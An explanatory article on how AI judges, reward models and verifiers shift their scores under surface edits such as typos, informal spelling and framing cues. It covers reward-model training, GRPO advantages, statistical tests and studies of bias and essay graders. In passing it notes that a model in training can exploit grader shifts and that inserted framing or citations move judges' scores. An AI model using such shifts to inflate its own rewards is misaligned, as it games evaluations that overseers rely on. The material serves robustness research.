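# Directional shifts and random noise in AI judgments under small input changes

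## How AI judges score text, and what a surface change is

Language models now grade a great deal of text, including student essays, code and the answers of other language models, and developers use many of those scores to train new models. The scores can change when somebody changes only the surface of a text, by misspelling a word, rephrasing a sentence or breaking a paragraph into bullet points. Some of this movement is random noise, which raises some scores and lowers others but leaves the average the same. Some of it is a directional shift, which tends to move scores the same way across many texts. The difference matters because averaging tends to cancel noise but not a directional shift, and because a model in training can learn to exploit the shift.

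### Three kinds of grader

An AI judge is a language model that somebody has prompted to score an output, compare outputs or label them. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for such judges on programming tasks, writes the procedure as

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

where p is the task, r is the response (or responses) to be judged, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and ⊕ stands for joining the three into a single prompt. J is the verdict that comes out. The formula is nearly trivial, but it makes one fact plain. The model receives everything as one stretch of text, with no separate channel for what a response means and how its author happened to spell it.

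The instruction q contains the criteria. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from preferences, reprints a well-known example from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this instruction, the judge must impartially compare two assistants' answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, without favouring an answer for its position or length. It then gives a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or C (a tie). A user can change these criteria by rewriting a few lines. The drawback of this flexibility, *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes, is that the output may depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness with which the model picks its words. Developers commonly set the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero to make ratings steadier.

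A reward model also takes in a question and an answer, but it outputs a single number, usually with no explanation. Its criteria come from training on answers that people or other models have compared or rated, and editing a prompt does not change them.

A verifier marks an answer right or wrong during training, normally with a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests it against a key. In Lambert's example, the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the model writes its result inside a "boxed" typesetting command. A simple pattern-matching rule extracts the number, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77. An execution-based checker runs the response. If the task is to write a Fibonacci function, unit tests call the function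 and check, among other things, that the tenth number is 55. Most setups require every test to pass, though some give partial credit. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges the response against a reference answer. If developers have only prompted the model to do this, it is also an AI judge, so the two categories overlap.

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that are rejected. For example, if the key holds "1/2" and the response ends in "0.5", a checker that matches strings of characters may reject the response, a false negative caused only by notation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic guide for engineers, lists this brittleness towards valid variations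 as a weakness of code-based graders in general. It also says that model-based graders can give different results on different runs.

Whether a score is an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. A score of 1 for a correct answer reached through faulty steps is right if the aim is a correct final answer, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning.

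### Scoring one output or comparing two

An AI judge can score a single response on a scale (pointwise) or choose the better of two (pairwise). Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses the same judge for both, with pointwise scores from 0 to 100 and a pairwise choice of A, B or a tie. Pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute mark. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, the judge grades each student's solution to a mathematics problem on its own, against a rubric and a reference answer, and gives partial credit for valid steps. Developers more often use pairwise comparison when they collect preferences for training.

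According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a judge that sees one response at a time may miss subtle differences because it has nothing to compare the response with, while a side-by-side comparison can magnify subtle differences that do not matter, such as tone. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

The judging format affects how a surface change shows up. If a typo moves a pointwise score from 72 to 70, the scores show the size and direction of the effect. In a pairwise comparison, the same typo changes the result only if the two answers were close enough for the verdict to flip. If both answers contain typos, the effects may offset each other.

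### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a question and two answers and marks the better one. The developer adds a small output layer to an existing language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. The developer then trains the whole model to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones.

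The standard way to do this rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that observed preferences reflect those strengths imperfectly:

P(1 over 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2. The symbols p₁ and p₂ are the two strengths, both positive. If p₁ is three times p₂, answer 1 wins three comparisons in four. A neural network, however, puts out numbers that may be negative, so Lambert follows the usual practice of writing each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score, p₁ = exp(r₁) and p₂ = exp(r₂). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) then gives

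P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95.

Training needs a quantity to push down, called the loss. For one pair it is

L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

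where x is the question, y⁺ the answer that the annotator preferred, y⁻ the rejected one, and r(x, y) the model's score for an answer y to x. When the preferred answer leads by one point the loss is about 0.31. When it trails by one point the loss is about 1.31, and the training procedure changes the model's weights more strongly. Averaged over many thousands of pairs, this pulls preferred and rejected answers apart. Some developers train on ratings instead, and then the loss is the squared gap between the model's score and the human one.

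The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five points to every score changes no probability, so a reward of 2.3 is meaningless without the rewards for other answers to the same question. An edit that lowers every answer's score by the same amount therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that lowers some scores more than others can change it.

The loss also doesn't depend on why the annotator preferred y⁺. If the preferred answers in the data happen to be longer, a reward model can reduce its loss by giving longer answers higher scores. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of a spurious correlation that a reward model may pick up, in *reWordBench*, a benchmark that rewrites the inputs of reward models. They add that preference datasets are usually small, which makes it easier to fit incidental features of style.

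### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-n, in which a model generates n answers to one question, a judge scores them all, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. The model doesn't change. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection returns the first. If a judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74, no better than generating a single answer.

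The example also shows why a good overall record can mislead. Best-of-n depends only on how a judge ranks answers to the same question. A judge might give high marks to every answer on easy questions and low marks to every answer on hard ones. Its scores would then track true quality well across a whole dataset but be useless for choosing among four answers to the same question.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it uses the scores to alter the model. The version that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model in training samples a group of G answers. A verifier or a reward model gives each one a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average for the group, and the result is the answer's advantage:

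Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

In this formula, rᵢ is the reward for answer i, "mean" is the average of the G rewards, "std" is their standard deviation (how widely they spread), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Other terms in the full objective limit how much a single update can change the model and keep it close to an earlier copy of itself.

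If a verifier correctly scores eight answers, two of which are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the wrong answers, the advantage of every answer in the group changes. The mean rises to 0.375, and the accepted wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.29 instead of −0.58. Training then encourages it as much as the two correct answers, whose advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.29.

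If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same subtraction removes any error that raises all eight rewards equally.

Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. It magnifies the signal from groups where nearly all the answers get the same verdict. A single accepted answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.875 under the variant Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. Lambert sees a case for both methods. The division favours questions on which the model almost always or almost never succeeds, but a lone success on a hard question may be just the example worth learning from. That argument assumes the accepted answer is correct, and a wrongly accepted answer would get the same advantage.

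### What a surface change is

A surface change is an edit to spelling, wording, punctuation, layout or framing that doesn't change the content being judged. Here are five versions of one answer to the question "Why does pasta cook slowly on a mountain?"

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower. |
| With typos | Water biols at a lower temperature on a mountian becuase the air pressure is lower. |
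| Informal | water boils at a lower temp on a mountain cuz the air pressure is lower lol |
| Paraphrased | On a mountain, reduced air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature. |
| Reformatted | **Effect:** water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. **Cause:** the air pressure is lower. |

All five give the same explanation, so a grader marking the physics has no reason to prefer one of them. Wu and colleagues write that an ideal reward model should give similar scores to a question and answer and to a rewritten version with the same meaning. The idea is older than AI judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. It includes an "invariance test", in which the tester makes an edit that should not affect the right label and expects the same prediction as before. The test needs no answer key, since the tester compares the system's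 output on the edited text with its output on the original. This is a large part of its appeal for essays or chat answers, where a correct score is hard to obtain.

A surface change can be made to the response, the question it answers, or the instructions to the judge. Studies differ in which of these they change, so one has to check before comparing their results. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) change only the text being judged. They swap neighbouring letters, write "u" for "you", stretch vowels and strip punctuation, but never add, remove or reorder content words. Wu and colleagues rewrite both the question and the answers in many of their tests.

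An edit is a surface change only relative to a task, so whether the grader should ignore it depends on what it is grading. In a spelling test, the second version in the table deserves a lower mark than the first. For an essay rubric that gives ten per cent for presentation, a small loss of marks for typos is correct. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) gives the example of random word insertions, which keep a passage's topic the same but affect whether its sentences are grammatical.

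Changes in style are harder cases. Wu and colleagues consider wrapping an answer in quotation marks. The meaning stays the same, but a reader could fairly call the result worse written, so a slightly lower score would not show a fault in the reward model. They therefore make the same edit to both answers in a pair and check whether the better one still ranks first. Any fair penalty for the quotation marks then applies to both. However, a ranking test cannot detect a penalty that lowers both scores equally, which would matter to a student whose essay is marked on its own.

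Some edits meant to change only the surface of a text also change its meaning. One wrong letter turns "the bridge is now safe" into "the bridge is not safe", and a paraphrase can drop a necessary qualification. Ryu and colleagues design their rules to avoid this but do not check every altered text, and Wu and colleagues accept that their more natural rewrites will not always preserve the meaning. When a score changes after an automatic edit, the grader may have reacted to the spelling or wording, or it may have responded correctly to a change in meaning.

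## Random noise and directional shift defined

Call the judge J, the original text x and the surface change T. The score change is

d = J(T(x)) − J(x)

so a negative d means that the altered text got the lower score. Suppose a judge gives an essay 7, and gives the same essay with typos 6. The drop may come from a general penalty for typos or from something about this essay. The judge might also have given the clean essay 6 on a second run. One pair of scores cannot settle the matter. It takes many texts, with several scores for each, to pull these explanations apart.

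### The parts of a score change

For text number i, the change splits into

dᵢ = m + uᵢ + (eᵢ′ − eᵢ)

The signed mean shift m is the average change over a stated set of texts. Item-to-item scatter, uᵢ, is how far text i's average change over many runs lies from m. The uᵢ average zero over the whole set. The terms in brackets are the judge's run-to-run variation, where eᵢ is the chance deviation in the run on the original text and eᵢ′ is the chance deviation in the run on the altered text.

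A shift is directional if m is not zero. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same criterion in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They count a judge as unbiased if its expected score stays the same when an answer is changed in a way that preserves its facts and logic. They tested seven judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable framing, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful, lowered the mean score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable framing, averaged over the five kinds that tended to raise scores, added only 0.02 to 0.24 points.

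How well a study can measure m depends on the other terms. Suppose somebody scores n texts R times each, before and after the change. If the runs vary independently and by the same amount in both conditions, the variance of the average change is

(σᵤ² + 2σₑ²/R) / n

where σᵤ² is the variance of the item-to-item scatter and σₑ² that of a single run. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra texts shrink both. Neither reduces m, so a larger study measures a directional shift more precisely but does not make it smaller. With one run per text (R = 1), the data cannot separate uᵢ from eᵢ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which models the errors in benchmarks scored by AI judges, uses three runs for this reason.

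### Two changes of equal size

In this invented example, a judge scores ten answers out of 10, and two different surface changes alter the scores.

| Answer | Original score | Change A | After A | Change B | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +2 | 9 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 6 | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | −2 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
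| 7 | 6 | +1 | 7 | −1 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | −1 | 7 | −1 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | +1 | 6 | −1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | −1 | 5.0 |

Every answer moves by the same number of points under A as under B, so the mean absolute change is 1 and the mean squared change is 1.4 in both cases. Of the three averages, only the signed mean shift differs, at 0 under A and −1 under B. The mean squared change under A is therefore all scatter, while under B 1.0 of it comes from the squared mean shift and 0.4 from scatter.

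With a pass mark of 6, each change flips four of the ten verdicts, a flip rate of 40%. Under A, two passes become fails and two fails become passes, so the number of passes stays at six. Under B, four passes become fails, so only two answers pass. If the original verdicts were all correct, accuracy falls to 60% under either change.

Correcting for chance agreement does not help. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

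κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement between two sets of verdicts and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce given how often each set says "pass". Comparing the original verdicts with the altered ones gives κ = 0.17 for A and 0.29 for B. The directional change gets the *better* mark, because with so few passes left the formula expects less agreement by chance.

The remedy is to count the flips in each direction separately. *The Wording Effect* (2026) does this for models that answer benchmark questions. It rewords each question without changing the correct answer, then records "positive drift" when a wrong answer becomes right and "negative drift" when a right one becomes wrong. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the rates of positive and negative drift show how far the benchmark score could have risen or fallen under other wordings.

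Comparing answers can also hide a directional shift, since an equal penalty on both leaves their ranking unchanged. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate the replies of language learners, calls an error relative if it changes the order of the replies, and counts a shift that moves every score together as absolute error only. Only the error that both answers share cancels out. Under change B, answers 1 and 7 go from one point apart to tied at 5, because their item-to-item scatter differs. If only one answer contains typos, the whole shift counts against it.

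### Repeatability and bias

A judge that returns the same verdict every time may seem trustworthy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. For 16 of the judges they measured both test-retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs, and position bias. To measure position bias they showed each pair of answers in both orders. Swapping the order leaves both answers as they were, so it is a surface change to the judge's prompt, and a judge indifferent to order would pick the first answer half the time. Their figure is the distance from that half:

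position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Of the judges tested, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, and also the largest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and 0.125. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both repeatable and nearly unbiased, with a reliability of 0.977 and a bias of 0.038. Reliability and position bias are separate properties, so a high figure for one is no evidence about the other. All the judges ran at temperature zero, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, which may have affected both reliability and bias.

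The absolute value in the formula also removes the sign. A bias of 0.192 means that the first answer won either about 69% or about 31% of the time, so the bias alone isn't enough to predict which answer gains.

Judges at the other end change their verdicts when nothing in the prompt has changed. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the model version, set the temperature to zero and ran four judges ten times on identical inputs. The share of pairs of runs that disagreed ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, to 9.7%. On the same benchmark as Haiku's 0.13%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs disagreed in 4.9% of pairs overall and in about 40% of pairs on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari suspects the serving hardware and software, for instance rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, but did not isolate the cause.

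To separate the effect of surface changes from this variation, a study needs a control in which the judge scores the original text twice. If typos flipped 5% of a judge's verdicts, that would be a clear effect for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro flips about that many on unaltered text. Run-to-run variation affects totals less. When Ayyagari ranked ten models with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. With two Claude Sonnet judges, however, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

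How many repeats does a stable verdict need? Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature of 1.0. The 29 pairs were deliberately close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and for one pair the figure reached 56%, which is possible because a tie is a third outcome. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched the full one:

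| Pairs | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 steady pairs | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unsteady pairs | 15 | more than 50 |

So 11 repeats are enough on average, but some pairs hardly need repeating and others remain unsettled after 50 runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores for a single answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a ten-point scale. The difference between two runs on the same text would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.85, so a one-point drop on a single essay could easily be noise.

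Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the majority answer, while Ayyagari's is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If eight runs out of ten give answer A and two give answer B, the first rate is 20% and the second is 36% (16 of the 45 pairs). The flip rate after a surface change is a third measure, which compares a verdict on the original text with one on the altered text.

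The benchmark for the 11 repeats is also the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. For example, a judge might pick the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time, independently on each run. If the order stays fixed, a majority vote over 11 runs picks the first answer about 92% of the time, so repetition reduces the noise but strengthens the bias.

### Hard cases for the definition

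Opposite directional shifts can cancel out when averaged across benchmarks. Xu and colleagues had a language model insert a plausible academic citation into answers from nine benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the mean shift was +0.21 on medical research questions (PubMedQA), −0.16 on social reasoning puzzles (SocialMaze), and about +0.02 over all nine benchmarks. Each benchmark supplied 500 answers, with a standard error of about 0.07, so the two extreme shifts are probably real, though selecting them from nine results exaggerates their size. The edit looks harmless in the pooled average, but someone grading only medical answers would see scores rise.

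The definition handles this because it refers to a stated set of texts. The same changes are a directional shift on PubMedQA and item-to-item scatter in the pooled set. A claim that an edit has no directional effect is incomplete unless it names the set, and it is worth first checking the set split by subject, length and original score. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) added irrelevant context to statistics questions and compared 30 answers to each original with 30 to each altered version, for 26 models. The differences in the number of correct answers centred near zero, but the paper rightly notes that this does not prove each edit neutral.

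A ceiling or a threshold can turn random error into a directional shift in reported scores. Suppose a judge's internal estimate of an answer is 9.5, the scale stops at 10, and typos add an error of one point, up or down with equal chance. The judge reports either 8.5 or 10, so the average reported score is 9.25, a quarter of a point below the internal estimate. High scores are common enough for this to matter. On MT-Bench, Ayyagari found a mean of 9.58 out of 10.

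A pass mark has a similar effect. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, worked out the mathematics for a different problem, how people estimate probabilities from memory. In their model a person counts remembered episodes in which an event happened and misreads each one with a small probability, in either direction. The same algebra applies to verdicts. Let P be the share of answers that pass, and let each verdict flip with probability k, whichever it is. The expected share of passes afterwards is

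P(1 − k) + (1 − P)k = P + k(1 − 2P)

With P = 0.8 and k = 0.1, the pass rate falls from 80% to 74%. With P = 0.5 it stays at 50%, and with P = 0.2 it rises to 26%. Passes and fails are equally likely to flip, but at P = 0.8 there are more passes to flip. Noise can therefore change an average without widening the spread of results. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) reports this effect in simulations of officers who decide whether to detain people after taking biased advice. Random error in the advice moved the median number of detentions towards the figure for unbiased advice, while the variation between simulations stayed about the same.

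These cases count as directional shifts because the definition depends on the scores, not on their cause. The cause does affect what to do about the shift, and one can look for it by comparing texts from different parts of the scale. Noise at the limits pulls high scores down and pushes low scores up, whereas a penalty lowers both. The texts need to be sorted by a separate run of the judge, not the one that serves as the baseline, because some texts scored high in the baseline by luck and will drop on any second run. Xu and colleagues instead told the judge to mark strictly, which lowered the average original score from about 8.5 to about 5.5. Unfavourable framing still lowered scores more than favourable framing raised them, so the ceiling does not explain that asymmetry.

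**A deterministic judge with irregular errors.** A judge that always returns the same score for the same text has no run-to-run variation, but its scores may still rise after one typo and fall after another. All of that movement belongs to uᵢ. Running the judge again reproduces it exactly, so averaging it out requires other texts or other typos in the same text. The movement counts as random noise as long as the changes have no consistent sign and follow no recognisable property of the text. This classification depends partly on what people have looked for. If somebody later notices that the scores rise whenever the typo falls in a technical term, part of the scatter turns out to be a directional shift on texts of that kind.

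If one edit in three lowers an answer's quality enough to deserve a three-point deduction, even a perfect judge will show a mean shift of −1, the same as under change B. Calling a shift an *error* therefore requires evidence that the edits did not change the content.

Such evidence is often weaker than the label "meaning-preserving" suggests. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates edits for robustness tests, used Llama-3.3-70B to check whether each original and its altered version meant the same. The average same-meaning rate was 0.67 for edits meant to preserve meaning and 0.15 for a control group meant to change it. The gap shows that the check detects real differences, but many supposedly harmless edits remain in doubt. Some of that doubt may come from errors by the checker, which is itself an AI judge reading altered text. Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence for four of their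 seven cues, which leave the body of the answer identical, and human raters confirmed that two kinds of rewrite preserved quality. The inserted citations are more debatable because they only had to look plausible, and a grader is right to take marks off for an invented reference.

### Which null hypothesis to test

For scores, the natural null hypothesis is m = 0. The simplest test related to it is the sign test. Drop the texts whose score did not change, and count how many of the remaining n went down. If ups and downs are equally likely, the probability of k or more downs is

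P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) πʲ (1 − π)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n, with π = 0.5

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts out of n. Doubling the result allows for a shift in either direction. Change B has eight downs and no ups, which gives p = 2 × 0.5⁸ = 0.008. Change A has four of each and gives no evidence of a shift.

The sign test does not assume a particular shape for the distribution, but it ignores the size of the changes. If nine texts gain one point and a tenth loses nine, the signed mean shift is zero, yet the test correctly detects that most texts gain (p = 0.02). To measure the mean shift, one should report the average change with a confidence interval.

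The same formula with another value of π is the general binomial test, and for verdicts the right value is not always 0.5. Take 1,000 texts on which a judge answered "None" 500 times, "A" 250 times and "B" 250 times. Suppose a surface change leads it to replace 12% of the verdicts under each label with one of the other two labels, chosen at random with equal probability. All 60 replaced "None" verdicts become "A" or "B", but only 30 of the 60 replaced "A" or "B" verdicts become "None", because the other 30 switch between "A" and "B". Tested against π = 0.5, this imbalance gives p ≈ 0.002, although the judge relabelled at random. The null that fits this kind of random relabelling is π = 2/3, which is exactly the share of changes out of "None" here (60 of 90).

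Random flips can also look like a directional shift when one of two labels is more common than the other. In the earlier example with an 80% pass rate and a 10% chance of flipping, 100 answers produce on average eight flips from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. Dividing the eight by the 80 initial passes and the two by the 20 initial fails gives a flip rate of 10% in both directions, so the apparent shift disappears.

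Equal flows are still the right null hypothesis for some questions. If a confused judge draws a new label from its usual mix of answers, half of them "None", the flows in and out of "None" balance. They also balance, on average, when the judge runs twice on the same text, because nothing distinguishes the first run from the second. Equal flows leave the total number of "None" verdicts unchanged, so a test against parity shows whether the average judgment moved, but not whether the judge has acquired a preference for naming a side. Ryu and colleagues, whose judges choose among these three labels, test against parity and reason that mere degradation would flip verdicts equally in both directions. That is true of some kinds of scrambling but not others. A small imbalance in such data needs the stricter comparison, though an imbalance of fifty to one would pass either test.

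Both tests also assume that the texts are independent. Twenty misspelled copies of one essay are not independent, and counting them separately makes a chance result look like strong evidence. The usual precaution is to combine the changes within each group of related texts and run the sign test on the groups.

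## Shifts caused by typos and informal spelling

Typos push some AI judges in a consistent direction and hardly affect others. A judge checking for social bias may find more of it in a misspelled passage than in a correctly spelled version. An essay grader may take marks off for informal English even when its instructions forbid this. The size of the shift varies widely with the model and the task.

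### Verdicts of social bias

Ryu and colleagues built their benchmark, FABLE, from 42 questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina. The researchers combined every question with 91 pairs of names, for 3,822 items, and had Llama-3.1-8B write a free-form response to each. The judge then labels each response by whether it leans towards the first person (A), the second (B) or neither (None). A and B count as biased verdicts, and None counts as neutral.

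The researchers altered each response in five ways. The typo version replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swaps two letters or drops one. The informal spelling version turns "the" into "da" and adds endings such as "idk", while the colloquial version uses particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, such as "lah" and "yaar". Another version removes punctuation and capitals. The combined version has informal spelling, typos and missing punctuation.

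At an intensity setting of 30%, each word of three or more letters has a 30% chance of receiving a typo, and about 27% of all words are altered. Ryu and colleagues consider this setting the closest to real writing, because roughly a quarter of the words in real text messages have nonstandard spelling. They compared each judge's verdict on the altered response with its verdict on the clean one. The judges disagree on clean text, so a shared answer key would have mixed those disagreements with the effect of the noise.

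These are the results for typos at 30%:

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Ratio | Change in share of biased verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 120 | +6.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 5.6 | +2.4 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 3.4 | +0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 1.3 | +0.2 points |

The last column, calculated here from the counts, shows the signed mean shift, with biased verdicts scored as 1 and neutral ones as 0. Llama-3.1-8B changed about 11% of its neutral verdicts to biased, but only about 0.1% of its biased verdicts to neutral. Anyone who used this model to compare a carelessly typed forum with an edited magazine would overstate the bias in the forum. For GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, the changes in the two directions nearly cancel out.

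Even mild noise produces much of the effect. Across the four judges, typos at 10% intensity caused 288 changes to biased and 37 to neutral, compared with 413 and 55 at 30% and 637 and 82 at 100%. Informal spelling at 30% (433 and 53) and the colloquial version (487 and 54) had effects similar to typos at 30%. Missing punctuation caused fewer changes to biased (197) but about as many to neutral (56). The combined condition caused more changes (530 and 79) than any other except typos at 100%. The two weaker judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, account for most of these changes.

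Since the 3,822 items share only 42 questions, a few odd questions could have caused the imbalance. Ryu and colleagues checked this by counting the changes in each direction separately for each question, using the combined condition at 30%. For Llama, changes to "biased" outnumbered changes to "neutral" on 41 questions, with one tie. For Qwen3, the split was 39 to 1, with two ties. Gemma changed so few verdicts that 22 questions tied, and its remaining split of 14 to 6 could be chance (p = 0.12). The researchers left out GPT-5.4 because its stored results lacked comparable item-level labels. They also reran Llama three times, damaging a different random selection of words each time. Each run produced between 253 and 288 changes to "biased" and three or four to "neutral".

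A "biased" verdict in FABLE means only that the judge named somebody. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether that person was the one the stereotype targets, and on some topics, such as disability, the names don't indicate who that is. In the combined condition, 258 of Llama's 288 new biased verdicts went to option B, which it already favoured on clean text, so part of the shift may be a fallback to a preferred label. The researchers raise another possibility, that a judge simply matches a damaged name to the option that looks most like it.

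The researchers acknowledge other limits. The noise came from rules rather than real users, and nobody established that the verdicts on clean text were right. All the responses came from one small model, chosen because its responses split evenly between neutral and biased. Such responses may be unusually ambiguous, and a judge would probably change its verdict less often on clearer ones.

### A stricter baseline

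Ryu and colleagues test whether the two flows are equal, but a judge that replaced verdicts at random with one of the other two labels could fail that test too, as the earlier example with 1,000 texts showed. With N as the share of neutral verdicts on clean text, the ratio of the two flows under such random relabelling would be

2N / (1 − N)

Ryu and colleagues do not make this comparison. The expected ratios below are a separate calculation from the label shares they publish.

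| Judge | Neutral verdicts on clean text | Expected ratio | Observed, typos | Observed, combined noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 2.5 | 120 | 288 to 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.9% | 2.5 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 56.5% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Llama and Qwen3 still show a clear asymmetry. Under typos, 85% of Qwen3's changes between neutral and biased went towards biased, where random relabelling would give 72% (p < 0.001). The binomial test behind that p-value treats the items as independent, so it overstates the certainty, but a split of 39 questions to 1 is unlikely to be a fluke. Gemma's figure is 78% against an expected 72%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 falls below its expected ratio.

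With typos, 31 of Gemma's judgments changed to "biased" and 9 changed from "biased" to another answer. That difference is too large to expect if changes in both directions were equally likely, so typos raised the share of passages Gemma called biased, by about half a percentage point. However, the imbalance is not evidence that typos gave Gemma a preference for naming someone.

Random relabelling also predicts that a judge abandoning A or B will choose None as often as the other name, regardless of the label shares. In the combined condition at 30%, Llama chose None in 0 of 183 such cases, Qwen3 in 19 of 64, Gemma in 22 of 34, and GPT-5.4 in 38 of 51. Llama and Qwen3, the two weaker judges, avoid the neutral label under noise. This is consistent with Ryu and colleagues' claim that a neutral verdict requires the whole passage, while a surviving fragment can support a biased one. GPT-5.4 shows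 the opposite tendency, choosing None more often than the other name.

The noise may not have caused all of GPT-5.4's changed verdicts. The three open models always chose their most probable output, so the same text would normally get the same verdict. GPT-5.4 ran through a commercial batch service, and at 30% intensity it changed about 2% of its verdicts under every kind of noise. Run-to-run variation would also produce a similar rate across noise types. Measuring how much of the 2% typos caused would require a second run on the clean responses.

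### Penalties in student grading

A penalty for errors or informal language can show more directly when the grader gives marks. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammar and spelling errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The non-native version of one algebra answer includes the phrase "2x is becoming 8". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt included instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

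Both models penalised all three kinds of rewritten essay:

| Rewrite | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |

All six penalties are statistically significant. The reported effect size for Llama on informal essays implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so nearly every essay must have lost about two points. Averaging across essays would therefore remove very little noise.

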